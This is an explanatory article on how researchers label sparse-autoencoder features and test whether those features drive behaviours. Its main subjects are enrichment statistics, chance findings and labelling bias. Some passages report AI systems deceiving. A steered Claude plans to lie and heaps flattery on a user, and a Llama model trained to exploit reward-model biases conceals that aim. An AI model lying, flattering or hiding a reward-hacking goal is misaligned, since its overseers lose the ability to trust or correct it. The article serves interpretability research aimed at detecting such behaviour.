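# Labelling sparse-autoencoder features by hand: how reliable the labels are, and whether the features drive the behaviours they are named after

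## Sparse-autoencoder features and the claim that one causes a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, or latent. Researchers read some of the text on which a feature is active, give it a short label such as "deception" or "code error", and then often use the label to explain something the model did. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have relied on this procedure since about 2023. However, nothing guarantees that a feature matches the concept its label names, meaning the thing in the world or in the model's conduct that the person writing the label had in mind.

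### Activations, neurons and the reason for a dictionary

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers can record these numbers exactly, but it is hard to know what they mean.

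Researchers moved away from interpreting individual neurons, the single numbers inside a model's MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time), partly because neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls the most famous example of such a "polysemantic" neuron, one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts along overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in many of them. On that view, the meaningful units are directions, and finding them takes an extra tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two more reasons for the move. Representations appeared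 to change from layer to layer, and recalling a single fact appeared to involve many neurons.

That case has weakened lately. Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Cammarata now thinks the field misread the cat-and-car evidence. The question is still open, though. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons on each token, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Going back to neurons would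 not solve the labelling problem, because neurons also need labels and someone has to show that the labels are right.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The version below comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time the medium-sized production model of the AI company Anthropic. Write x for the activation vector of one token, with D entries. The encoder turns x into one number per feature, the feature's activation:

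fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of D weights for feature i, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", aᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature is therefore either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The sum runs over all F features, b is a learned constant vector, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the direction that the feature adds to the model's activity when it is active. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small:

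L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² penalises bad reconstruction. The sum after λ penalises activity, so that the SAE learns to use few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could shrink every fᵢ and stretch every dᵢ to match, which would lower the penalty and change nothing else. Newer designs often get sparsity by a rule. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features per input, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn activation thresholds.

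A toy case with D = 3 and b = 0 shows the arithmetic. Let x = (3.1, 5.4, 2.0). Suppose the encoder gives feature A an activation of 5 and feature B an activation of 2.5, and leaves all others at zero. A's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B's is (0, 0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Then

x̂ = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 1.5, 2) = (3, 5.5, 2)

The leftover x − x̂, called the error term, is (0.1, −0.1, 0). It adds 0.02 to the loss, and the sparsity penalty adds 7.5λ. In real SAEs the error term is much larger. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. They reported that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The unexplained part can matter to the model's computation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traced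 how two small models make verbs agree with their subjects, and its account of the computation failed badly without the residual-stream error terms.

The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity but has no term for human concepts, so researchers can only hope that the sparse pieces turn out to be meaningful. Much SAE work also assumes that each dictionary entry stands for a single thing a person could understand in isolation. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls this the "monosemanticity assumption".

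Researchers can also change a feature while the model runs. To move feature i from its present activation to a chosen value c, they replace x with

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to see how the output changes. In the toy case, raising B from 2.5 to 10 gives x′ = (3.1, 9.9, 8.0). Ablation removes the feature's contribution to see what the model loses. Zero ablation sets c = 0 and gives (3.1, 3.9, 0.0). Mean ablation sets c to the feature's average, which gives (3.1, 4.2, 0.4) if that average is 0.5. All three edits leave the error term in place. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an experimenter who replaces x with an edited x̂ also discards the error term, and then cannot tell the effect of the edit from the damage done by poor reconstruction.

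### How features got names like "deception"

Nobody can read through millions of features, so Templeton and colleagues searched for particular ones. They gave the model a prompt about a topic and noted which features were most active. Often they used several prompts together and discarded features that also responded to contrasting prompts. For each candidate, they found the 20 texts that activated it most strongly in a large sample of web and other public text, and read passages from them. These top-activating examples are still the usual basis for a label. The resulting labels included "sycophantic praise", "secrecy or discreetness", "biding time / hiding strength" and "treacherous turns".

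Some of these names are more ominous than their example passages. The examples for "treacherous turns" include complaints about companies that change everything once an acquisition closes and platforms that add advertising after becoming dominant. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an early set of reader's notes, objected even to the harmless, well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

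Templeton and colleagues steered the model with some features as well as reading example texts. When they held the sycophantic-praise feature at five times its observed maximum, Claude heaped praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses". With the secrecy feature at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. They also gave caveats, which have been repeated less readily in later work than the feature names. They wrote that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and that the mere existence of such features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. They added that a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function, and that their example texts contained none of the human–assistant dialogue on which Anthropic had finetuned the model. Steering with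 some features produced hateful text, but they noted that this did not mean the model would write such text when operating normally.

### The usual path to a behaviour claim

Today a researcher more often starts from a behaviour than from a topic. The path has four steps.

1. Collect examples of the behaviour, say transcripts in which a model gives an answer it demonstrably knows to be false, and usually a comparison set of honest answers.
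2. Find features with enrichment, meaning that they are more active on the behaviour than on the comparison text by some score.
3. Name those features from their top-activating examples.
4. Explain the behaviour by the name: the model lied because its deception feature was active.

The last step is the behaviour claim, which says that a labelled feature drives the behaviour it is named after. This claim is causal, while the earlier steps are all observational. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes the mismatch similarly, saying that researchers discover features observationally and then use them for interventions. In one of the paper's examples, ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of the model's answer.

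The name makes it hard to see the gap between what a feature responds to and what it causes. Researchers first use "deception" to summarise some passages, perhaps film dialogue and forum posts, and then use it to explain why the model gave a false answer. If they had called the feature number 24,580 throughout, a reader would immediately ask what it had to do with that answer.

### Three claims under one label

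Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active while a model gives a false answer. Someone who cites the feature might mean that it fires on deception, that the model represents deception at that point, or that the feature caused the false answer. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false.

The claim that the feature fires on the concept is about inputs. Testing it requires predicting whether the feature will fire on passages the labeller had not seen, including near misses such as sarcasm or fiction for a "deception" label. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a grading scheme in which a label that rests only on selected activating examples counts as weak evidence. Templeton and colleagues had stronger evidence for their "code error" feature. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typing errors in English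 prose.

It is a stronger claim that the model represents the concept there, because a feature can respond to something that often occurs with the concept. For example, stories about liars have their own vocabulary, and *Case Study*, an unsigned web assessment of SAE features, offers "formal language + negation" as an alternative reading of a supposed deception feature. Separating the two requires passages in which cue and concept vary independently, such as passages that express the same meaning in different words or use the typical words without the meaning. A control for the method itself is also useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained on randomised models earned interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models in several settings, so a good average score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The lack of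 an active feature is also weak evidence that the model does not represent a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

A system may not use a variable even if it really represents it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, using cases from both brains and language models, that an experimenter can often read a variable off a system's internal state even though the system doesn't use it in the task at hand.

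Showing that a feature causes a behaviour requires an intervention. The researcher changes the feature, leaves the error term alone, and checks that the behaviour shifts as the label predicts, and by more than it does under an equally large change in a random direction, without broadly damaging the model's other abilities. Templeton and colleagues tested the "code error" feature this way, though not with all of those controls. When they raised it on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they pushed it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

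Steering a feature upward shows that it *can* cause a behaviour. Explaining a false answer that the model gave unprompted requires knowing whether the answer depended on the feature, and ablating the feature tests this more directly. Ablation is not conclusive, because a model that used the feature may still produce the same output by another route when the feature is removed.

A successful edit can also mislead, as Lamsiyah and colleagues show with a small example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the output is the sum of coordinates 2 and 3. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. Only coordinate 3 causes this difference, since coordinate 1 doesn't affect the output and coordinate 2 is 0 for both inputs. Patching copies A's component along a chosen direction into B. If the direction is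 (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, matching A. The direction distinguishes the two inputs and editing it produces the right output, so a researcher would have good reason to think the label confirmed. But the edit took its signal from coordinate 1, which doesn't affect the output, and acted through coordinate 2, which is normally inactive, so the unedited model never used this route. Testing coordinates 1 and 2 separately would have revealed the problem. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing this part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the part does in the ordinary computation), which is what a behaviour claim is about.

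### Validity and reliability

The distinction between validity and reliability, from measurement theory, helps to sort the errors. A label is valid if it correctly describes both what the feature responds to and what it does. A result is reliable if it would be the same with another rater, another sample of text or another training run of the SAE.

Labels can be reliable and still wrong. Ten people who read the same twenty melodramatic passages may all label a feature "deception" when it responds to melodrama. *Case Study* treats low reliability as a ceiling on validity, since an instrument that gives a new result each time cannot be giving the right one. This seems correct for claims about the model but is probably too strict for claims about one particular dictionary, because a feature that no other training run reproduces can still have an accurate label, and steering it can still have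 the effect the label implies. However, the researcher can no longer assume that the feature is part of the model rather than an accident of one training run. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) addresses unreliability within a single dictionary. If a feature fails to activate when the same meaning is expressed in different words, an explanation built on it will be hard to reproduce, however carefully someone chose the label.

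## Picking features that fire more during a behaviour

To find candidates for a label, researchers rank every feature in the dictionary by how much more it fires on texts that show the behaviour than on other texts. Some of the tens of thousands of features will always rank highest, even if none of them has anything to do with the behaviour.

### One score per feature

A feature has an activation on every token, so a text of 64 tokens gives 64 numbers. Researchers pool these into one number, usually by taking the maximum or the mean, and the choice affects which features look important. Suppose one feature reaches 8 on one token and is 0 on the other 63, so its maximum is 8 and its mean is 0.125. Another feature stays at 0.5 throughout, so its maximum and mean are both 0.5. Maximum pooling ranks the first feature higher, but mean pooling ranks the second higher.

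Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, compared step-by-step reasoning with general web text. They used each feature's maximum activation in a text to keep the most salient activation and reduce the influence of length and repeated cues. They also cut their texts into 64-token chunks, which probably does more than using the maximum to remove the effect of length. A feature that fires at random on 1% of tokens will fire at least once in about 47% of 64-token texts and in nearly every 640-token text. On uncut texts, using the maximum would make this feature look typical of whichever group had longer texts.

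The next step is to score each feature. A common choice is Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means in units of the ordinary spread within a group:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s, where s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

Here m₁, s₁ and n₁ are the mean, standard deviation and number of the pooled activations on behaviour texts, and m₂, s₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for comparison texts. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

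Suppose a feature's pooled activations are 6, 4, 2 and 0 on four behaviour texts and 3, 1, 0 and 0 on four comparison texts. The means are 3 and 1, the variances are 6.67 and 2, and s is 2.08, so d is 2 / 2.08 = 0.96.

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour text has a higher pooled activation than a randomly chosen comparison text, with a tie usually counting as half. In the example, the behaviour text has the higher activation in 11 of the 16 pairings and ties in 2, which gives (11 + 1) / 16 = 0.75. A useless feature gets 0.5. Only the order of the activations matters, so one very large value cannot inflate the score.

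The frequency ratio compares how often the feature fires at all. Ma and colleagues add 0.01 to both frequencies so that the ratio stays finite when a feature never fires on the comparison texts. If any positive activation counts as firing, the ratio in the example is (0.75 + 0.01) / (0.50 + 0.01), or about 1.5.

The researcher then sorts the features by score and reads the top of the list. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100. The average d on their main shortlists ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For one model and layer, Ma and colleagues repeated the selection with ROC-AUC and with the frequency ratio, and mostly got the same features.

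However, a high-ranking feature does not necessarily have a strong effect on the model's output. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied four scores that researchers use to choose features for steering, including differences in mean activation and in firing frequency. In one experiment, they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the mixed sets steered the model better than the original top 100. They explain this partly by the fact that an SAE often splits one concept among several similar features, whose scores can differ widely even when their effects are comparable.

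### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers who want to know what a round of training changed can keep the texts fixed and vary the model. OpenAI's search for "persona" features, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), took this route. The procedure passes the same evaluation conversations through the original model and the fine-tuned one, leaves out the system message, averages each feature's activation over the remaining tokens, and subtracts:

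Δᵢ = (mean activation of feature i in the fine-tuned model) − (mean activation of feature i in the original model)

When the original and fine-tuned models process identical text, differences in how much their features fire can't be due to wording or length. But fine-tuning changes more than the behaviour of interest. A model trained on bad medical advice has also been trained on a lot of medical text, and its medical features may shift for that reason alone. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore replaces the original model with a reference model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that shifts due to the domain should cancel. It then takes the 200 features that increase most in each domain and prioritises those that appear in several domains.

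The researchers then selected features by hand, based on each feature's explanation. This is common, but it lets the label affect the selection. If the researchers drop features with dull or puzzling explanations, the remaining list will look more coherent than the original ranking, and a reader who sees only that list cannot tell how many features they discarded.

### What chance alone produces

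Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, none of them related to the behaviour, and each group has 100 texts. If the features are independent and their pooled activations are roughly normal, each feature's d is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14.

The largest of 65,536 such draws is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the centre, so the best feature will have a d of about 0.6. The hundredth largest is about 3 standard deviations above the centre, so the cutoff for a top-100 shortlist is a d of about 0.4. The shortlisted features would appear to have medium-sized effects, but all of those effects would be noise. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would pass about 3,300 features.

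The same calculation for larger groups shows that more texts help a great deal. The last column gives the d a feature needs to pass a Bonferroni correction, explained below.

| Texts per group | Best d by chance | Top-100 cutoff by chance | d needed after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 3,573 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Real features break both assumptions. They are sparse, and many fire on only a few texts. Suppose a feature fires on 3 of the 200 texts. The chance that all three are behaviour texts is about 1 in 8. In that case the frequency ratio is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4, but d is only about 0.25 if the three activations are equal. A dictionary with 10,000 features this rare would contain about 1,200 with a frequency ratio of 4 by chance. When Ma and colleagues ranked features by frequency, they guarded against this by also requiring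 a d of at least 0.3, an ROC-AUC of at least 0.6 and a corrected significance test.

Features are also correlated, which reduces the effective number of independent draws, so the highest score expected by chance may be lower than 0.6. Correlation also means that similar features score high by chance together. If ten of them respond to the same chance pattern in the sample, they will look like ten separate confirmations of one idea at the top of the list.

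### Inflated winners and circular tests

Selection exaggerates real effects too. If 1,000 features all have a true d of 0.3 and are measured on 100 texts per group, their measured values will scatter around 0.3, and the highest will typically be about 0.76. On new texts, that feature will fall back to about 0.3. Almost any feature at the top of a ranking is there partly because its measurement error happened to be positive.

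The problem is worse when a researcher tests a shortlist on the texts used to choose it. In the pure-noise example, the top 100 features have an average d of about 0.46. If the researcher standardises the features' activations and adds them up, the small accidental differences accumulate faster than the noise, and the sum has a d of about 4.6. It would rank a behaviour text above a comparison text more than 99.9% of the time on the original texts, but only half the time on new ones. Reporting only the result on the original texts would make a set of irrelevant features look like an almost perfect detector.

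Neuroscience had this problem earlier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper also cites later work which found that circular analyses had inflated correlations between brain activity and behaviour, and a study in which different teams reached different results from the same brain-imaging data.

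### The freedom to choose

Researchers have to choose a layer, a pooling rule, a score and a cutoff before they can rank features. Ma and colleagues shortlisted 100 features, the data-attribution work shortlisted 200 per domain, and *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), which compared a model before and after training on threat-related images, shortlisted 1,000.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, give enough detail to show how much these choices matter. They studied the narrow, philosophical vocabulary that small chat models use when asked an introspective question such as "what fascinates you?". In Qwen3-1.7B, they counted features specific to this vocabulary at four depths and found none at layer 12 but 11 at layer 24. When they loosened the definition of "specific", the count at layer 24 rose to 36. Ten nouns met their numerical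 criteria for the vocabulary, but they dropped "nature" and "universe" as too generic. Keeping those two would have raised the number of behaviour texts from 1,633 to 1,775. Each choice is reasonable and openly reported, but another careful team could easily have made different ones.

Searching five layers of 65,536 features, instead of the one in the earlier example, would raise the best score expected by chance only from about 0.61 to 0.66. The greater danger is probably that researchers prefer the layer or pooling rule whose top features have the most striking labels. No formula can correct for that afterwards, because the number of alternatives they would have accepted is unknown.

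### Corrections and null comparisons

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 65,536 features and an overall rate of 5%, each feature needs a p-value below 0.05 / 65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. This keeps the chance of one or more false discoveries to at most 5%, but many real differences are too weak to pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features to a chosen level, q. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is below q × rank / (number of tests), and keeps that feature and every one before it. With q at 10%, the threshold for the fortieth smallest p-value is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. Guo and colleagues applied this correction within each task when they selected features observationally, but they argue for selecting by gradient attribution when the aim is to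 intervene.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) built a synthetic "knockoff" of each feature, with the same pattern of correlations but no link of its own to the labels. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier on the features and knockoffs together, and counted a feature as a discovery only if its weight exceeded its knockoff's by a sufficient margin. On positive and negative film reviews, this kept 129 of 512 features at a target false-discovery share of 10%, so about 13 of the 129 may be false.

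The guarantee covers only the features Enkhbayar tested, which were the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768, so rare features were left out. It also depends on treating sparse activations as if they followed a normal distribution. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the tested features are noise or spurious correlation. That seems too strong, because a feature can miss a statistical threshold and still carry some signal.

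A permutation test requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the data. The researcher shuffles the labels "behaviour" and "comparison", scores every feature in the dictionary again, and notes the highest score. Repeating this many times shows how high the best score gets by chance. Because the whole dictionary is scored each time, the test accounts for the number of features and the correlations between them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled the labels on their texts 200 times. The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55 with the real labels, while with shuffled labels it averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

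They used raw differences for this test because their standardised ranking score came out higher for random labels than for real ones. That score divides each feature's difference by the spread of differences across all features. The spread is wide with real labels, because many features differ between the groups. Shuffling the labels shrinks it to almost nothing, so the largest chance difference can be many times the spread away from the average.

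The shuffle also has to respect the structure of the data. If the texts come in matched pairs, the researcher should swap labels within pairs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this and reruns the same selection rules after each shuffle, including shortlist sizes and thresholds, so that the shuffled and real results are comparable. Texts from the same prompt also need care. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sampled 100 answers to each of 40 prompts, and answers to the same prompt resemble each other. Shuffling individual answers treats them as 4,000 independent pieces of evidence, which overstates the evidence, although a 22-fold gap would probably still pass a stricter test.

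As with interpretability scores, a copy of the network with random weights can serve as a control, and the dead-salmon paper recommends running the whole analysis on one. Even an untrained network passes on information about which words are in the input, so a method may detect "sentiment" in one.

Another useful baseline is a set of random features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* used one for a small network that forecasts market volatility. The standard procedure produced five families of concepts that were stable across training runs, but only one stood out when the effect of changing its features was compared with the effect of changing random ones.

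### Resampling, fresh data and rules set in advance

A researcher can use a bootstrap to check whether the ranking is stable. This involves drawing a new sample of the same size from the existing texts, allowing repeats, ranking the features again, and doing this several hundred times. In 500 rounds, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's first-ranked feature stayed within ranks 1 and 2 (a 95% interval). Of two other features they later studied, one ranged from 8 to 17 and the other from 3 to 22. All three stayed in the top 50 in every round, so their place on the shortlist is secure, but the difference between ranking third and ranking tenth means little.

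Stability selection turns the same idea into a rule. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes a version in which a feature must be selected in at least 70% of resamples. Features that fall below this threshold may still be informative.

These checks matter because a ranking can be unstable even when the average scores are steady. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ranked features by how well one language model could predict their activity from a description written by another. When they drew a new random set of example texts from the same corpus, the new top ten and top twenty overlapped with the earlier ones about as much as random lists would, or less, under three of their four metrics. Yet the average scores stayed fairly steady across most of the conditions they tried. Their score differs from enrichment, but the same problem could arise with any ranking.

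The simplest way to avoid inflated scores for the selected features and circular tests is to pick features on one set of texts and measure them on another that played no part in the choice. Guo and colleagues selected candidates on 7,063 prompts and made all their later measurements on 1,755 others. Researchers need to split the data before making any decision that depends on the results, including which layer to use. If they change the pooling rule after seeing the held-out scores and then measure again, they are using the held-out set for selection too.

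Researchers can also write down their criteria before they run the analysis. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this when they later screened their 50 top-ranked features for any whose effect changed in kind under stronger steering. Their rule flagged one candidate, which they rejected on inspection, and they reported that they had found none. Without a fixed rule, it would have been tempting to adjust the threshold until a feature qualified.

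### Real differences with the wrong cause

None of these remedies helps when the two groups of texts differ systematically in something other than the behaviour, because they only correct for chance differences from sampling.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 false answers and 100 honest ones, and 80 of the false answers but only 20 of the honest ones are about medicine. A feature that has no connection with honesty activates at 5 on every medical text and 0 on everything else. Its group means are 4 and 1, the standard deviation in each group is 2, and Cohen's d is about 1.5. The feature easily passes a Bonferroni correction. Its difference in means is larger than in any permutation, and it keeps its rank in a bootstrap. It does just as well on held-out texts from the same source, because they have the same imbalance. If the researcher compares false and honest answers about medicine only,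 the difference is zero.

This method finds topic features so easily that people use it for that purpose. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) scores each feature by its mean activation on prompts about a target topic minus its mean on general reference prompts. A search for "deception" features applies essentially the same formula to deceptive and honest texts, so a feature can score highly because the texts differ in subject rather than in honesty.

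Ma and colleagues' contrast is deliberately open to this problem, because they were examining a common procedure. One of their reasoning datasets consists of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the comparison texts come from the general web. The groups differ in whether the text contains reasoning, but also in subject, formality and stock phrases. Reasoning traces are full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let". With 1,000 texts per group and dictionaries of the sizes they used, chance would give an average d of about 0.13 to 0.15 for the top 100 features. Their average was at least 0.675, so the enrichment is not due to chance. Yet in their main experiments, 45% to 90% of the shortlisted features became more active when the researchers inserted just a few associated tokens into ordinary text.

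Sometimes the way a group is defined guarantees the confound. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sorted introspective answers by whether they contained certain nouns, so any feature that responds to those nouns was bound to score well. This suited their purpose, because they were studying the use of that vocabulary. They compared the answers containing the nouns with two other groups: introspective answers without them, and answers to practical questions about things like soup and car repair. They then averaged the two contrasts, which makes it harder for a feature to score well just by responding to introspective questions. For Gemma-2-2B, though, only 47 introspective answers lacked the nouns, compared with 1,953 that had them, so the first contrast is based on little evidence.

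### Matched pairs and the concealment study

Matched pairs remove many confounds. The researcher finds or writes two responses to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and compares feature activations within each pair. Whatever the two share, such as the topic and the user's tone, cancels out, but they may still differ in length or phrasing as well as in the behaviour. A stricter design keeps the response identical and changes the context. For example, "The answer is B" can be true after one question and false after another, so any difference in activation on those words must come from the text before them.

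An independent researcher looked for features associated with concealment in a public version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that its makers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) and to hide this aim. A dataset released with it contains 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, with one response in each pair concealing the aim and the other confessing it. The researcher ran these existing responses through the model, averaged the layer-50 activations over each response, encoded each average with an SAE of 65,536 features, and tested every feature. After Bonferroni correction, 43 features differed significantly between the two kinds of response, and the researcher reports that they were consistently more active on concealment.

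Averaging the vectors before encoding them can give a different result from encoding each token and then averaging the features' activations. If a feature's encoder output is 8 on one token and −1 on nine others, its average activation is 0.8, because the negative values become zero. But the average encoder output is −0.1, so the feature is inactive when the SAE encodes the averaged vector. The method can therefore miss a feature that fires briefly but strongly, perhaps at the word where a response becomes evasive. Only 54 features reached p < 0.001. Chance alone would produce about 66 if all 65,536 were active, which suggests that most of the dictionary was inactive in these averages.

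When the researcher averaged over the whole conversation, the signal disappeared. The two conversations in a pair share the prompt and the earlier turns, so including them dilutes the difference. If the response makes up a fifth of the tokens, the difference shrinks to about a fifth, while the variation between conversations remains. A paired test would cancel much of that variation, but the published code runs an unpaired test, even though the researcher describes the tests as paired. Measuring only the response is reasonable because the concealment happens there, but a result that depends on this choice is more convincing if the researcher made it before seeing either result.

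The differences are also small. If the reported p-values come from the unpaired test, the feature with the largest difference in activation has a d of about 0.15, and the one with the smallest p-value has a d of about 0.27. A d of 0.27 would correspond to an ROC-AUC of about 0.58 if the activations were normally distributed. With 3,573 responses on each side, even a d of 0.12 is significant after the correction. One of the five features the researcher lists as significant has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the stated threshold.

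The researcher reports that the signal recurred in a separate release of the dataset. It was absent from a larger dataset that contrasts exploiting the reward model with not exploiting it, which makes it less likely that the features respond to a general property of preferred answers. But the top examples suggest that the features may respond to wording. The feature with the smallest p-value often fired on phrases like "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…", and the one with the largest difference fired on openings such as "That's an excellent question…". Evasive answers may well contain more of both, in which case a feature that detects stock phrases would fire more on those answers even if it played no part in the evasion.

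The most informative check was to run the same pairs through the original Llama model, which had not been trained to conceal anything. The "excellent question" feature showed a difference of 0.020 there, half the 0.040 in the trained model. Another feature, which had replicated without passing the Bonferroni correction, showed a larger difference in the original model than in the trained one. For these two features, much of the enrichment evidently comes from the text itself. A third feature had a difference of 0.017 in the trained model and almost none in the original, so training changed its response to these texts. That makes it the best candidate of the three for a causal test, although the researcher did not steer or ablate any of them.

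## Naming a feature by hand

A shortlist of enriched features contains only numbers until a person or a language model describes each feature in words. The labeller usually works from one page of evidence per feature.

### What the labeller sees

Researchers call this page a dashboard. It is mostly top-activating examples, with the tokens that activated the feature highlighted. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors read the 20 strongest examples of each feature. The dashboards in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had 15 examples, each cut to 16 tokens, or about a dozen words. That is enough to recognise a topic or a stock phrase, but rarely enough to tell whether a speaker is lying, because that depends on what the speaker knows.

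A dashboard usually also lists the output words that the feature promotes. A language model has an output vector uₜ for every token t in its vocabulary, and it makes a token more likely the better the final residual stream lines up with that vector. Ignoring some rescaling, each unit of activation of feature i therefore changes the score of token t directly by about

wₜ = uₜ · dᵢ

The dashboard lists the tokens that the feature promotes most. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a case in which this list determined the label. A feature in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, fired on function words and punctuation marks that seemed to have nothing in common. The tokens it promoted most were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, so it evidently helped the model predict female pronouns.

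The formula leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature. It can mislead even in a one-layer model, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE paper from Anthropic. For example, a feature might promote certain words but fire only where other features make those words very unlikely.

The labeller guesses at a pattern from this evidence, checks it against the remaining examples and writes a short phrase, which can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because it also covers many passages where the feature doesn't fire. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it leaves out the firings after "won't". The broad label looks perfect on a dashboard, which shows only passages where the feature fires.

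### How confirmation bias enters

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it. A researcher who is checking a shortlist for deception features, and sees 20 scenes in which characters hide letters and dodge questions, will probably label the feature "deception". Someone who expected to find features for literary genres might label it "domestic fiction" after reading the same scenes.

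The labeller also sees only the strongest firings. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, a sample of 30 million tokens contains 30,000 firings, and a dashboard of 20 examples shows fewer than one in a thousand of them. Bricken and colleagues studied an Arabic-script feature in a one-layer model. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. So if a "deception" feature was at a tenth of its maximum when the model gave a false answer, the examples at the maximum are poor evidence of what the feature was responding to.

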